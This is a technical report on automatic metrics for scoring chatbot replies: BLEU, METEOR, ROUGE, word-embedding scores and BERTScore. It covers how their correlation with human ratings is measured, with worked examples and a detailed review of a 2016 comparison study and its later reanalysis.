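# Automatic metrics for dialogue quality and how well they agree with human ratings

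## What a dialogue metric must do and how its agreement with people is measured

An automatic dialogue metric is a program that scores a chatbot's replies. Developers want them because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and every change to a system requires new ones. Early metrics, borrowed from machine translation, count the words a reply shares with a human-written one. Later metrics compare meanings using word vectors, use a model trained to predict human ratings, use a classifier trained to tell machine replies from human ones, or prompt a large language model to act as judge. Researchers test nearly all of these metrics by collecting human ratings of a set of replies and measuring how closely the scores follow the ratings.

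In this report, the context is the conversation so far, and the response is the reply being scored, whether a model wrote it, a program retrieved it from a corpus or a person typed it. A reference response is a human reply to the same context, against which the response is compared. A referenced metric needs a reference response, while an unreferenced metric scores the response from the context alone.

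Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, list five requirements for an evaluation method. It should run automatically, give the same result when repeated, correlate with human judgments, tell different systems apart, and explain which features of a system affect its quality. They knew of no method that met all five. Correlation with human judgments is especially important because a fast, repeatable score is of little use if people disagree with it.

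### Why open-ended conversation is hard to score

A program that books restaurant tables is comparatively easy to evaluate, because the user either gets a table that fits the request or doesn't, and fewer turns are better. Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, put chatbots in a separate category because they lack such a signal of task completion or user satisfaction. Fewer turns are also not better for sociable chatbots, since their builders want long conversations, as Deriu and colleagues note.

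*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty of scoring a reply against a reference. One speaker asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The reference response is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model replies "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The model's reply is sensible, but it shares no words with the reference, so a metric that counts shared words gives it zero. Recognising synonyms would not help, because the reference declines the suggestion and the model's reply accepts it. Both replies are good because they fit the context, and the reference is only one of many replies that would have.

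An experiment by Lowe and colleagues suggests that context only loosely determines the next reply in a dialogue. They showed people a context and five candidate replies, the real one and four drawn at random from the same corpus. Paid crowdworkers picked the real reply 66% of the time for movie dialogue and 74% for Twitter, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of their errors were probably due to haste, because eight computer science students reached 88% on Twitter. But the students reached only about 70% on movie dialogue, so even they mistook a random line from another film for the real reply fairly often.

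Another way to test a dialogue model is to have it pick the true reply from a list, which Lowe and colleagues recommend as one test among several. This measures how well the model chooses a reply, but it does not score replies the model writes itself.

### BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE

BLEU is IBM's metric for machine translation. Its premise, as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, put it, is that a translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. BLEU measures closeness in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n, one counts the n-grams of the response that also occur in the reference (m_n) and divides by the number of n-grams in the response (l_n):

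p_n = m_n / l_n

Repeating a word more often than the reference does adds no matches. If the reference contains "movie" once, the response "movie movie movie" gets one match out of three. The formula that Liu and colleagues print divides by the reference's count, which would make the fraction a recall (the share of the reference that the response covers), but BLEU's designers divide by the response's count, which makes it a precision.

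Precision alone would favour very short responses, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP, and multiplies it by the geometric mean of the precisions:

BP = min(1, exp(1 − reference length / response length))

BLEU-N = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BLEU usually uses N = 4. Its brevity penalty reduces the score of a three-word reply such as "Sure, why not?" to exp(−2), or about 14%, of its original value when the reference has nine words. This is reasonable in translation, where the source text roughly determines the length, but in conversation a short answer is often the best one.

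*ROUGE*, Lin's 2004 paper on scoring summaries, contains a pair of sentences that can show how BLEU is calculated. The reference is "police killed the gunman" and the response is "police kill the gunman". Three of the response's four words match, so p_1 = 3/4. Of its three pairs of adjacent words, only "the gunman" matches, so p_2 = 1/3. The sentences are the same length, so BP is 1. BLEU-2 is then the square root of 3/4 × 1/3, which is 0.50. BLEU-4 is 0, because no run of three words matches and one zero makes the whole product zero. The scrambled response "the gunman kill police" also gets a BLEU-2 of 0.50, although it reverses who killed whom.

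Smoothing is the standard fix for the zeros. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven kinds. One replaces a zero count with a small number, 0.1 in their tests. Another adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of each n-gram precision for n of 2 or more. On the police example, the first gives a BLEU-4 of 0.19 and the second gives 0.50. A BLEU-4 score for a single short reply therefore means little unless the smoothing method is known. BLEU as originally designed has less need of smoothing because it adds up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, and a large set of translations will contain at least one four-word match.

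METEOR and ROUGE, the other two word-overlap metrics that dialogue researchers borrowed, put more weight on recall. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) aligns the two texts word by word, first by exact form, then by stem ("computers" with "computer"), then by synonym. It combines precision P and recall R as 10PR/(R + 9P), and subtracts up to half the result when the matching words are scattered across many separate chunks. Lin's ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the response. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. It does distinguish the two police sentences, scoring "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and the scrambled version 0.50.

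BLEU has since lost favor even in translation. For example, *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that BLEU ranked translations from Spanish into Esperanto little better than chance, while metrics based on trained models agreed substantially better with people.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding replaces a word with a list of numbers, a vector. Programs such as Word2Vec compute these vectors from the company that words keep in a large body of text, so that words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

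cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With invented two-number vectors, "movie" at (4, 1) and "film" at (3, 1) have a similarity of 13 / √(17 × 10), or 0.997, while "movie" and "shoe" at (1, 4) have a similarity of 8/17, or 0.47. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. In the cinema example, cosine similarity would link "film" in the model's reply to "movie" in the context. A referenced metric would miss this link because it doesn't use the context, and the reference contains neither word.

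### How people rate responses

Raters either talk with a system and grade the conversation, or read a context with one response and grade the response. Most research on metrics uses the second method, because every rater then sees the same material. For example, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from their computer science department to grade responses from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). Other researchers recruit crowdworkers. A response's human score is the average of its grades.

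Ratings depend on the question put to raters. Deriu and colleagues describe a scheme in which raters judge separately whether a response makes sense and whether it is specific to the context. "I don't know" often makes sense without being specific. The numbers on a rating scale also have no fixed meaning. Papineni and colleagues wondered whether a 4 on a five-point scale equals a 6 on a seven-point one. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) still describes human evaluation of dialogue as highly sensitive to task design and instructions.

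Before trusting the ratings, researchers check whether the raters agree with one another. Raw agreement is misleading because two people who grade at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters use all five grades equally often, so they would agree on 20% of responses by chance, and they actually agree on 60%. Then κ = 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. If both give mostly 4s and 5s, chance agreement might be 50%, and the same 60% gives a kappa of only 0.20. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which suits a scale where 4 versus 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers whose kappa with the others fell below 0.2; the median was about 0.55, which they describe as moderate to strong agreement. Any remaining noise in the ratings tends to lower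 every metric's correlation with them.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

With a metric score x and a human score y for each response, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends on order only. Five responses are enough to show the difference:

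| Response | Human rating | Metric score | Rank by metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 14 | 5 |

The averages are 3 and 4. The products of the deviations add up to 29 and the squared deviations to 10 and 130, so the Pearson correlation is r = 29/√(10 × 130) = 0.80. The metric ranks the responses as people do except that it swaps B and C, and the Spearman correlation is 0.90. If E had scored 4 instead of 14, both correlations would be 0.90, so the extreme score lowers Pearson but doesn't affect Spearman. In other data an extreme score can just as easily inflate Pearson, which is a reason to report both. Some researchers prefer Kendall's tau, which compares responses two at a time and subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. Here that is 9/10 − 1/10 = 0.80.

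*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a 2025 contest whose organisers judged dialogue metrics by their Spearman correlation with human annotations. Neither Spearman nor Pearson correlation depends on the scale of the scores, so a metric whose scores all lie between 0.01 and 0.05 can correlate perfectly with ratings from 1 to 5. The square of Pearson's r is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight line through the metric's scores accounts for, so r = 0.20 leaves 96% unexplained.

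### Response-level and system-level correlation

Suppose several systems each respond to the same contexts. Response-level correlation compares the metric and human scores for each response. System-level correlation first averages each system's scores over all contexts and then compares the averages, so ten systems give ten data points no matter how many responses people rated.

System-level and sentence-level correlations can differ enormously. On translations from Chinese by seven systems, Banerjee and Lavie report a correlation of 0.964 between METEOR and human scores at system level, but an average of only 0.331 across sentences within each system. Averaging explains much of the gap. Each system's score was averaged over 920 sentences, which shrinks independent random errors by a factor of about 30 (the square root of 920) and makes modest differences between systems visible. Averaging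 does not shrink systematic errors, so a metric that scores one system's phrasing too high will also score that system too high on average.

A metric can also improve without any change in its system-level correlation. Chen and Cherry found that the best smoothing method raised BLEU's sentence-level tau from 0.165 to 0.236 on translation into English, but its system-level Spearman correlation was 0.887 with every method they tried.

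Which level matters depends on the use. A metric that is right on average is enough for deciding which of two chatbots to release, but picking the best of several candidate replies, or rewarding a model for good ones during training, requires agreement on single responses. It is not always clear which level a paper reports, and "response-level" covers several calculations. The correlation can be computed over all responses pooled together, or within each context or each system and then averaged. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, tested twelve combinations of grouping method and correlation coefficient on 32 metrics. On a widely used set of rated summaries, no two combinations ranked the metrics identically, and other datasets gave similar results. Pooling all responses and computing Pearson correlation was best at telling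 metrics apart. System-level grouping was worst, as might be expected given that their dialogue data had only five systems.

### Sampling error

A correlation from a limited number of responses is an estimate, and another sample would give another value. The statistician Ronald Fisher devised the usual way to attach an interval to it. One first converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n pairs of scores. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval for z, and reversing the conversion turns its ends back into correlations.

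If r = 0.20 on 100 responses, then z = 0.203 with a standard error of 1/√97 = 0.102. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.004 to 0.402, which converts to an r of about 0.00 to 0.38, so the metric could be nearly worthless or moderately useful. With 400 responses, the interval for r narrows to 0.10 to 0.29, since halving the width takes roughly four times as many rated responses.

System-level correlations are more uncertain because n is the number of systems. BLEU's correlation on the seven Chinese systems was 0.817, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.97. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes its correlations as sensitive to noise because they cover only nine systems, and it emphasizes relative patterns.

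Small samples remain common in dialogue research. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that imitate human users, checks its judge model against people on 100 conversations per metric. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between a judge model and people on intentionality, based on 50 samples. If that is a Pearson correlation, its 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.56.

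Fisher's formula also assumes that the pairs are independent and roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Ratings on a five-point scale fit that distribution only loosely, and dialogue data are often not independent. In the study by Liu and colleagues, each volunteer graded 100 responses per dataset, five for each of 20 contexts. If one odd context misleads a metric on all five responses, the sample holds less information than 100 independent cases would, and the formula understates the uncertainty.

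## Scores that compare word vectors: embedding average, greedy matching and vector extrema

Cosine similarity compares two words, but a response and its reference usually have several words each, so an embedding-based metric needs a rule for turning many word vectors into one score. Liu and colleagues tried three such rules on dialogue. Embedding average and vector extrema each reduce the response and the reference to one vector apiece and take the cosine between them, while greedy matching pairs up individual words. All three are referenced metrics. They use ready-made embeddings and need no human ratings or training of their own. The embeddings should come from text that doesn't overlap with the dialogues under test.

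In the formulas below, A is the reference, B is the response, n_A and n_B are their word counts, and e_w is the embedding of word w.

### Embedding average

The simplest rule takes the mean of the word vectors in each text and compares the two means:

ē_A = (1/n_A) × Σ e_w, over all words w in A

Embedding average = cos(ē_A, ē_B)

Liu and colleagues' formula divides by the length of the summed vector instead of the number of words. The score is the same, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

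Averaging comes from latent semantic analysis (LSA), a forerunner of Word2Vec that computes word vectors from a table of which words occur in which passages. *The Measurement of Textual Coherence with Latent Semantic Analysis* (Foltz and colleagues, 1998) used LSA to measure a text's coherence by comparing the vectors of adjoining segments. *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) reports that, on sentences about the heart, this measure had a correlation of 0.93 with readers' comprehension scores. Adjoining sentences in a coherent text share a topic but rarely have the same meaning, so this early use of the score measured relatedness, whereas a dialogue metric uses it to judge whether one reply is as good as another.

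Liu and colleagues also cite *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, in which Mitchell and Lapata (2008) describe averaging as the most common method but argue for a different one. They object that adding vectors lumps the contents of two words together, when one word should pick out the relevant part of the other. For example, "the fire glowed" is similar in meaning to "the fire burned", but "the face glowed" is closer to "the face beamed". They had 49 volunteers rate the similarity of sentence pairs like these, and multiplying the vectors entry by entry matched the ratings better than adding them. But a zero in either vector makes that entry of the product zero, a problem that would get worse with each word added to a sentence.

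### Greedy matching

Greedy matching gives each word in one text the cosine of its most similar word in the other text, and averages these values:

G(A→B) = (1/n_A) × Σ max cos(e_w, e_v), where w runs over the words in A and the maximum is over the words v in B

Greedy matching = ½ × [G(A→B) + G(B→A)]

The two directions can give very different scores. Suppose the reference has two words with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the response is the single word (1, 0). The response's only word has a perfect match in the reference, so G(B→A) = 1. One of the reference's words has a perfect match in the response and the other has a cosine of 0, so G(A→B) = 0.5. G(B→A) works like precision and would give a high score to a very short reply that contains one right word, while G(A→B) works like recall and would give a high score to a long, rambling reply that contains the right words somewhere. Averaging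 the two gives 0.75 and makes the score the same whichever text comes first.

Liu and colleagues credit greedy matching to Rus and Lintean's *A Comparison of Greedy and Optimal Assessment of Natural Language Student Input* (2012). Rus and Lintean worked on tutoring software that had to decide whether a student's typed answer meant the same as an expert's. They had already proposed greedy matching for short texts in *Measuring Semantic Similarity in Short Texts through Greedy Pairing and Word Semantics*. The new method in *A Comparison* was optimal matching, which pairs words one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

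Optimal matching did only slightly better than greedy matching. On 499 pairs of student and ideal answers about biology, with LSA as the measure of word similarity, optimal matching agreed with human judges on 64.3% and greedy matching on 61.5%. Always answering "same meaning" would have scored 54.7%. One reason to prefer one-to-one pairing is that greedy matching lets several words share a partner. If the reference contains "movie", the response "movie movie movie" gets a perfect G(B→A), and only the other direction lowers the score. BLEU would count only one match.

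### Vector extrema

Vector extrema also builds one vector per text, but it keeps only the most extreme value in each position. If max_d and min_d are the largest and smallest values that any word in the text has in position d, the text's vector has the entry

max_d if max_d > |min_d|, and min_d otherwise

The score is the cosine between the two resulting vectors. Liu and colleagues take it from *Bootstrapping Dialog Systems with Word Embeddings*, a 2014 paper by Forgues and colleagues.

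Vector extrema uses extreme values because a plain average gives "the" as much weight as "film". Common words occur in many different contexts, which pulls their vectors towards the origin, while the vectors of more informative words lie further out. The extreme values should therefore come mostly from informative words. This expected advantage disappears if a program first scales every embedding to length 1, as many do to simplify the cosine, because common words then lie as far out as any others.

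### The three scores on one example

Let the reference words be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the response words (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so each cosine is just the sum of the products of matching entries:

| | Response word (0.8, 0.6) | Response word (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference word (1, 0) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Reference word (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For greedy matching, the largest value in each row and each column is 0.8, so the scores in both directions and their average are also 0.8.

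For embedding average, the mean vectors are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.7). Their dot product is 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40, and each has length √0.5, so their cosine similarity is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

For vector extrema, the reference becomes (1, 1). In the response, 0.8 is further from zero than −0.6 in the first position and than 0.6 in the second, so the response becomes (0.8, 0.8). This points in the same direction as (1, 1), so the score is 1.0, even though no response word has the same vector as any reference word. The combined vector does not show that its two values came from different words.

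A small change in one word vector can also change the vector extrema score sharply. If the first response word is replaced with (0.61, 0.79), the score is 0.99. If it is replaced with (0.59, 0.81), which is almost the same vector, −0.6 becomes the most extreme value in the first position and the score drops to 0.15. With hundreds of positions instead of two, a single sign flip affects the score much less, but flips can happen in many more positions.

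### Word order, context and antonyms

All three formulas treat a text as a bag of words. They use sums, maxima and minima, which don't depend on order, so any rearrangement of the reference scores a perfect 1.0. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the response "the gunman killed police" scores 1.0 on all three. BLEU-2 gives it 0.58, since only one of its three word pairs occurs in the reference. The embedding scores are therefore worse than n-gram counts at detecting changes in word order. Mitchell and Lapata make the same point about averaging with two sentences that use almost the same words. In one, an office worker with a drinking problem "hit the bottle", and in the other, a drunk office manager hit a sales worker with a bottle.

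None of the three formulas includes the conversation's context. The context can affect the score only through the reference, which a person wrote after seeing it. With the reference fixed, the response "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" gets the same score whether the other speaker has just suggested a movie or asked for help with the dishes.

The embeddings themselves make antonyms hard to tell from synonyms. Word vectors are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" appear in similar contexts. In a sample from a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms, Landauer and colleagues found that latent semantic analysis (LSA) gave both kinds of pair cosines of about 0.18, more than 12 times the figure for unrelated words. LSA cosines could therefore be used to identify related words, but not to tell whether their meanings were similar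 or opposite.

Later embeddings have the same weakness. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, included "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as well as "pricey" and "costly". They then adjusted the existing vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms, moving synonyms closer together and antonyms towards right angles. This raised the Spearman correlation between GloVe's cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity from 0.41 to 0.58.

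The three dialogue scores could use such adjusted vectors, but these would help only where a single word expresses the opposite meaning. If the reference is "I am happy" and the response is "I am not happy", every reference word has a perfect match, and so does every response word except "not". If the best match for "not" has a cosine of 0.4, the response words average 0.85 and greedy matching gives (1 + 0.85)/2, or 0.93. Separating "happy" from "sad" in the embeddings would not lower this score, because "sad" appears in neither sentence.

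### Two failures on Twitter

Liu and colleagues selected two Twitter exchanges in which the embedding scores and the human raters disagreed sharply. In one, a speaker asks how many people a stadium can hold and gets an answer. In the reference response, the speaker says they now know the capacity, gives thanks for the information and adds "great evening". The tested response was "makes sense. thanks!" Raters liked it, since it serves the same purpose as the reference, but its embedding scores were low. The researchers attributed this to the metrics' inability to separate the important words from the rest.

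Length probably contributed too, at least for greedy matching. Without the username, the response has three words and the reference has thirteen. Even with a perfect match for "thanks", reference words such as "capacity" and "evening" have no close match in the response, and they count as much as "thanks".

The other exchange begins with someone who has "never felt more sad". The listener asks why, and the speaker warns that it's a long story and thanks the listener for caring. In the reference response, the listener doesn't mind hearing it, has all day, and says "youre welcome". The response being scored was "i know, i 'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" Raters scored it low, but the embedding scores were high. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores mostly to the word "i", which occurs twice in each text, and to "happy" and "welcome", which may be close together in the embedding space.

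They suggest that these scores measure topicality, meaning how closely a response matches the topic of the reference. Some older LSA results fit this reading. On a vocabulary test, the vector for "physician" was slightly closer to "nurse" (0.47), which is on topic but wrong, than to "doctor" (0.41). Staying on topic has some value in a chatbot, and a topicality score may well catch a reply drawn at random from another conversation. It is much less useful for choosing between two on-topic replies when one of them congratulates a miserable person. This would help explain why the three scores correlated only weakly with human ratings on Twitter.

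Averaged vectors have worked well for grading student essays. Landauer and colleagues report that LSA scores agreed with expert graders about as well as the experts agreed with one another, even though LSA ignores word order. But an essay is much longer than a tweet, and all the students are answering the same question, so word choice is a good indicator of how much each one knows. Landauer and colleagues also warn that LSA does best on averages over many cases and often goes wrong on individual sentences, which is a problem when scoring a three-word reply.

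Liu and colleagues still thought vectors for whole sentences were the most promising direction, because word-overlap metrics would need too many references to match every reasonable reply. They also suggested giving more weight to important words and taking the context into account.

### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) keeps greedy matching but takes its word vectors from BERT, a Google language model trained to predict hidden words in text. Word2Vec and GloVe give a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT computes a new vector for each word in each sentence, so "ran" has different vectors in "the horse ran" and "the color ran". Researchers call these vectors contextual embeddings, but "contextual" refers to the sentence around the word, not the conversation.

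To compute BERTScore, one runs the reference and the response through the model separately, takes the cosine between every word in one and every word in the other, and keeps the best match for each. (BERT splits rare words into pieces, and the matching then works on the pieces.) In the notation used above:

Precision P = G(B→A)

Recall R = G(A→B)

F = 2PR/(P + R)

BERTScore's F differs from the older greedy score only in its vectors and in how it combines the two directions. The greedy score takes their plain average, while F takes their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower value. For the one-word response with P = 1 and R = 0.5, F is 0.67 and the plain average is 0.75.

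Zhang and colleagues generally recommend F, but the best choice can depend heavily on the task. For twelve image-captioning systems, the correlation with human judgments was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F and −0.11 for precision. They tested the metric on translation and captions, not on dialogue, so their results don't show which of the three works best for dialogue.

An optional weighting responds to the complaint about unimportant words. Each word counts in proportion to its inverse document frequency:

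idf(w) = −log(share of reference texts that contain w)

A word that occurs in every reference gets a weight of 0, and a word that occurs in one reference out of a hundred gets 4.6. This weighting helped on captions but made little consistent difference on translation. For the reply to the sad speaker, it would reduce the credit for "i" and give more weight to the match between "happy" and "welcome". The score would therefore fall only if the vectors for those two words are further apart in BERT than in the older embeddings.

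Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because they fall in a narrow range. BERTScore's developers therefore estimated a baseline b, the average score of a million pairs of random sentences, and used it to calculate a rescaled score, (F − b)/(1 − b). One English-to-German translation system had a raw F of 0.867 and a rescaled score of 0.656. These figures imply that b was about 0.61, so even unrelated sentences typically score about 0.61 with the model used to compute them. Rescaling doesn't change any correlation with human ratings.

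The choice of model and of layer within it also matters, because such models compute a new set of vectors at each of their 12 or 24 layers. Middle-to-late layers worked best, and the final ones were clearly worse. Zhang and colleagues chose the layers using human ratings of translations, so BERTScore has been tuned somewhat on ratings, though not trained on them. The reference is a much better guide to quality in translation than in conversation.

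BERTScore's contextual vectors partly fix the problem with word order. The PAWS test set contains sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Each metric's result is the probability that it scores a true paraphrase above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. BLEU fell from 0.71 on ordinary question pairs to 0.53 on PAWS, while BERTScore fell from 0.76 to 0.69. A version of BERT trained on such swaps reached 0.83 on PAWS.

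Small changes of fact remain a weakness. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations by human score and by BERTScore, with 1 as the most similar to the reference. One translation has English where the reference has German, in a sentence about poor language skills as a hurdle to getting into the labour market. People ranked it 558th and BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another replaces Monday with Tuesday, and people ranked it 413th while BERTScore ranked it 135th. Like antonyms, German and English occur in the same kinds of sentence, but swapping them changes the meaning. BERTScore can also rank a translation too low. It ranked "1,80 metres" 551st as a translation of "5ft 11in", while people ranked it 124th.

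BERTScore still doesn't use the conversation, and better vectors cannot fix that. Even a metric that compared meanings perfectly would give a low score to the sensible reply in the cinema example, because that reply disagrees with the reference.

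## The 2016 study that compared nine metrics with human ratings

By 2016 many researchers were using BLEU to evaluate chatbots, although there was little evidence that its scores matched human ratings of dialogue. Liu and colleagues compared nine metrics with human ratings: BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L, embedding average, greedy matching and vector extrema. The correlations were weak on Twitter conversations, and none was significant on technical chat. In a reanalysis the next year, most of BLEU's apparent agreement with the ratings disappeared. The main objections to the study are that it used few responses, had only one reference response per context, and scored responses one at a time, although BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets.

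### Contexts, responses and raters

The contexts came from Twitter and from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help one another with technical problems in the Ubuntu operating system. From each source, the researchers took 20 contexts and gave each context five responses:

- a random utterance from elsewhere in the test set
- a reply retrieved by TF-IDF, a method that matches texts by their distinctive words
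- a reply retrieved by the Dual Encoder, a neural network that estimates how well a candidate reply fits a context
- a reply written by HRED, a neural network that generates text word by word
- a new reply written by a person

The true reply served as the reference. The researchers removed it from the pool before the retrieval models searched, so that a model could not retrieve it and get a perfect score.

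The 25 computer science volunteers graded every response for appropriateness. Of these, 23 passed the agreement check, and 225 of the 253 pairs among them had a kappa above 0.4. The researchers didn't ask about fluency, because people had written four of the five responses to each context.

To see how well one group of people predicts another, they split the raters at random into two halves. The halves' average ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 for both Twitter and Ubuntu. (The paper also prints a Pearson correlation of exactly 1.0 between the halves. This is presumably a mistake, since points on a perfect rising line would have a Spearman correlation of 1 too.)

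This agreement means that noise in the ratings can explain little of a metric's low correlation with them. If two halves correlate at 0.95, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of the full average at 2 × 0.95/(1 + 0.95), or 0.97. Noise in the ratings would then multiply a metric's correlation by about √0.97, lowering it by 1% to 2%.

### The correlations

| Metric | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
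|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

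On Twitter, BLEU-2 did best, but its Pearson correlation of 0.39 leaves 85% of the variation in ratings unexplained. The Spearman correlations of BLEU-2, BLEU-3, BLEU-4 and the three embedding scores were statistically significant, meaning that a metric unrelated to the ratings would reach such values less than 5% of the time. The ranking of the metrics is much less certain. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval for the Spearman correlation of 0.17 to 0.52 for BLEU-2 and 0.03 to 0.40 for embedding average, so the data can't show that BLEU-2 was better than embedding average.

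On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with human ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest that good answers there contain technical words that the models rarely produce, and that acceptable answers may vary more than on Twitter. But with 100 responses, a metric could correlate with human ratings without the result being significant. The interval for BLEU-4's correlation runs from −0.08 to 0.31, which includes values as high as the embedding metrics' correlations on Twitter.

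### Why BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 added nothing

BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 were close to zero for most responses, because a response to a tweet rarely shares a run of three or four words with the reference. Only four responses had a BLEU-4 above 10⁻⁹. Yet on Twitter, BLEU-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings was almost as high as BLEU-2's.

This is a side effect of smoothing. Suppose that no run of three or four words matches, and that smoothing replaces p_3 and p_4 with the same tiny number ε. If there is no brevity penalty,

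BLEU-4 = (p_1 × p_2 × ε × ε)^(1/4) = √ε × √(BLEU-2)

The constant √ε affects every score equally, and taking a square root preserves order, so BLEU-4 would rank these responses exactly as BLEU-2 does, except that the brevity penalty and the details of smoothing change the order slightly. Liu and colleagues therefore describe BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 as a scaled, noisy version of BLEU-2, and recommend BLEU-2 if one must use BLEU for dialogue. They add that BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 might do better on a larger test set with more non-zero scores. The few responses with a genuine long match score millions of times higher than the rest, which probably explains why the Pearson correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.14 while Spearman barely changed.

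### Sensitivity to length and common words

The word-overlap metrics also gave higher scores to responses of about the same length as the reference. The researchers divided the Twitter responses into 47 that were close to the reference in length and 53 that differed by roughly six words or more. Average BLEU-2 was 0.074 in the first group and 0.042 in the second, and BLEU-1 and METEOR also dropped significantly. Human ratings (2.66 and 2.57) and embedding average (0.66 and 0.62) hardly changed.

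BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score of a response that is shorter than the reference. A longer response also scores lower, because its extra words seldom match the reference and so reduce precision. The raters weren't grading the reference, so they had no reason to care about its length.

In another check, the researchers deleted punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"). This reduced BLEU-2's Spearman correlation on Twitter from 0.36 to 0.20 and its Pearson correlation from 0.39 to 0.13. If BLEU-2 had been measuring similarity of content, deleting words with little content should not have lowered the correlations this much.

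### Precise scores that barely tracked the ratings

Before turning to the human ratings, Liu and colleagues compared whole models by their embedding scores, as many developers would. On Ubuntu, HRED had an embedding average of 0.580, and an LSTM language model, a simpler neural network, had 0.130. The 95% confidence intervals were only ±0.003. On Twitter, the Dual Encoder scored 0.597 and the weaker of two TF-IDF methods scored 0.483, each ±0.002.

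These results are not strong evidence about which model converses better, because embedding average had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu. A tight confidence interval only means that the average would be about the same on another sample of conversations. Even a measure unrelated to conversation quality would have a tight interval on a large enough test set.

The researchers conclude that nobody should use a metric on a new task without first checking it against human ratings on that task. This is sound advice, but the study doesn't show that the embedding scores ranked the models wrongly. The volunteers never graded the LSTM's responses, and a metric with a weak response-level correlation can still detect a large difference between two models' averages.

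### The leftover speaker markers

BLEU-2's good result on Twitter depended largely on a flaw in the data. Each utterance began with a marker for the first, second or third speaker, left over from preparing the text for HRED. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), four of whom had also worked on the 2016 study, removed the markers and recalculated the correlations in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*.

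BLEU-2's Spearman correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.065 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.26). The correlations for BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 fell from 0.34 to 0.14, BLEU-1's from 0.17 to −0.03, and ROUGE-L's from 0.12 to −0.08. None of these results was significant.

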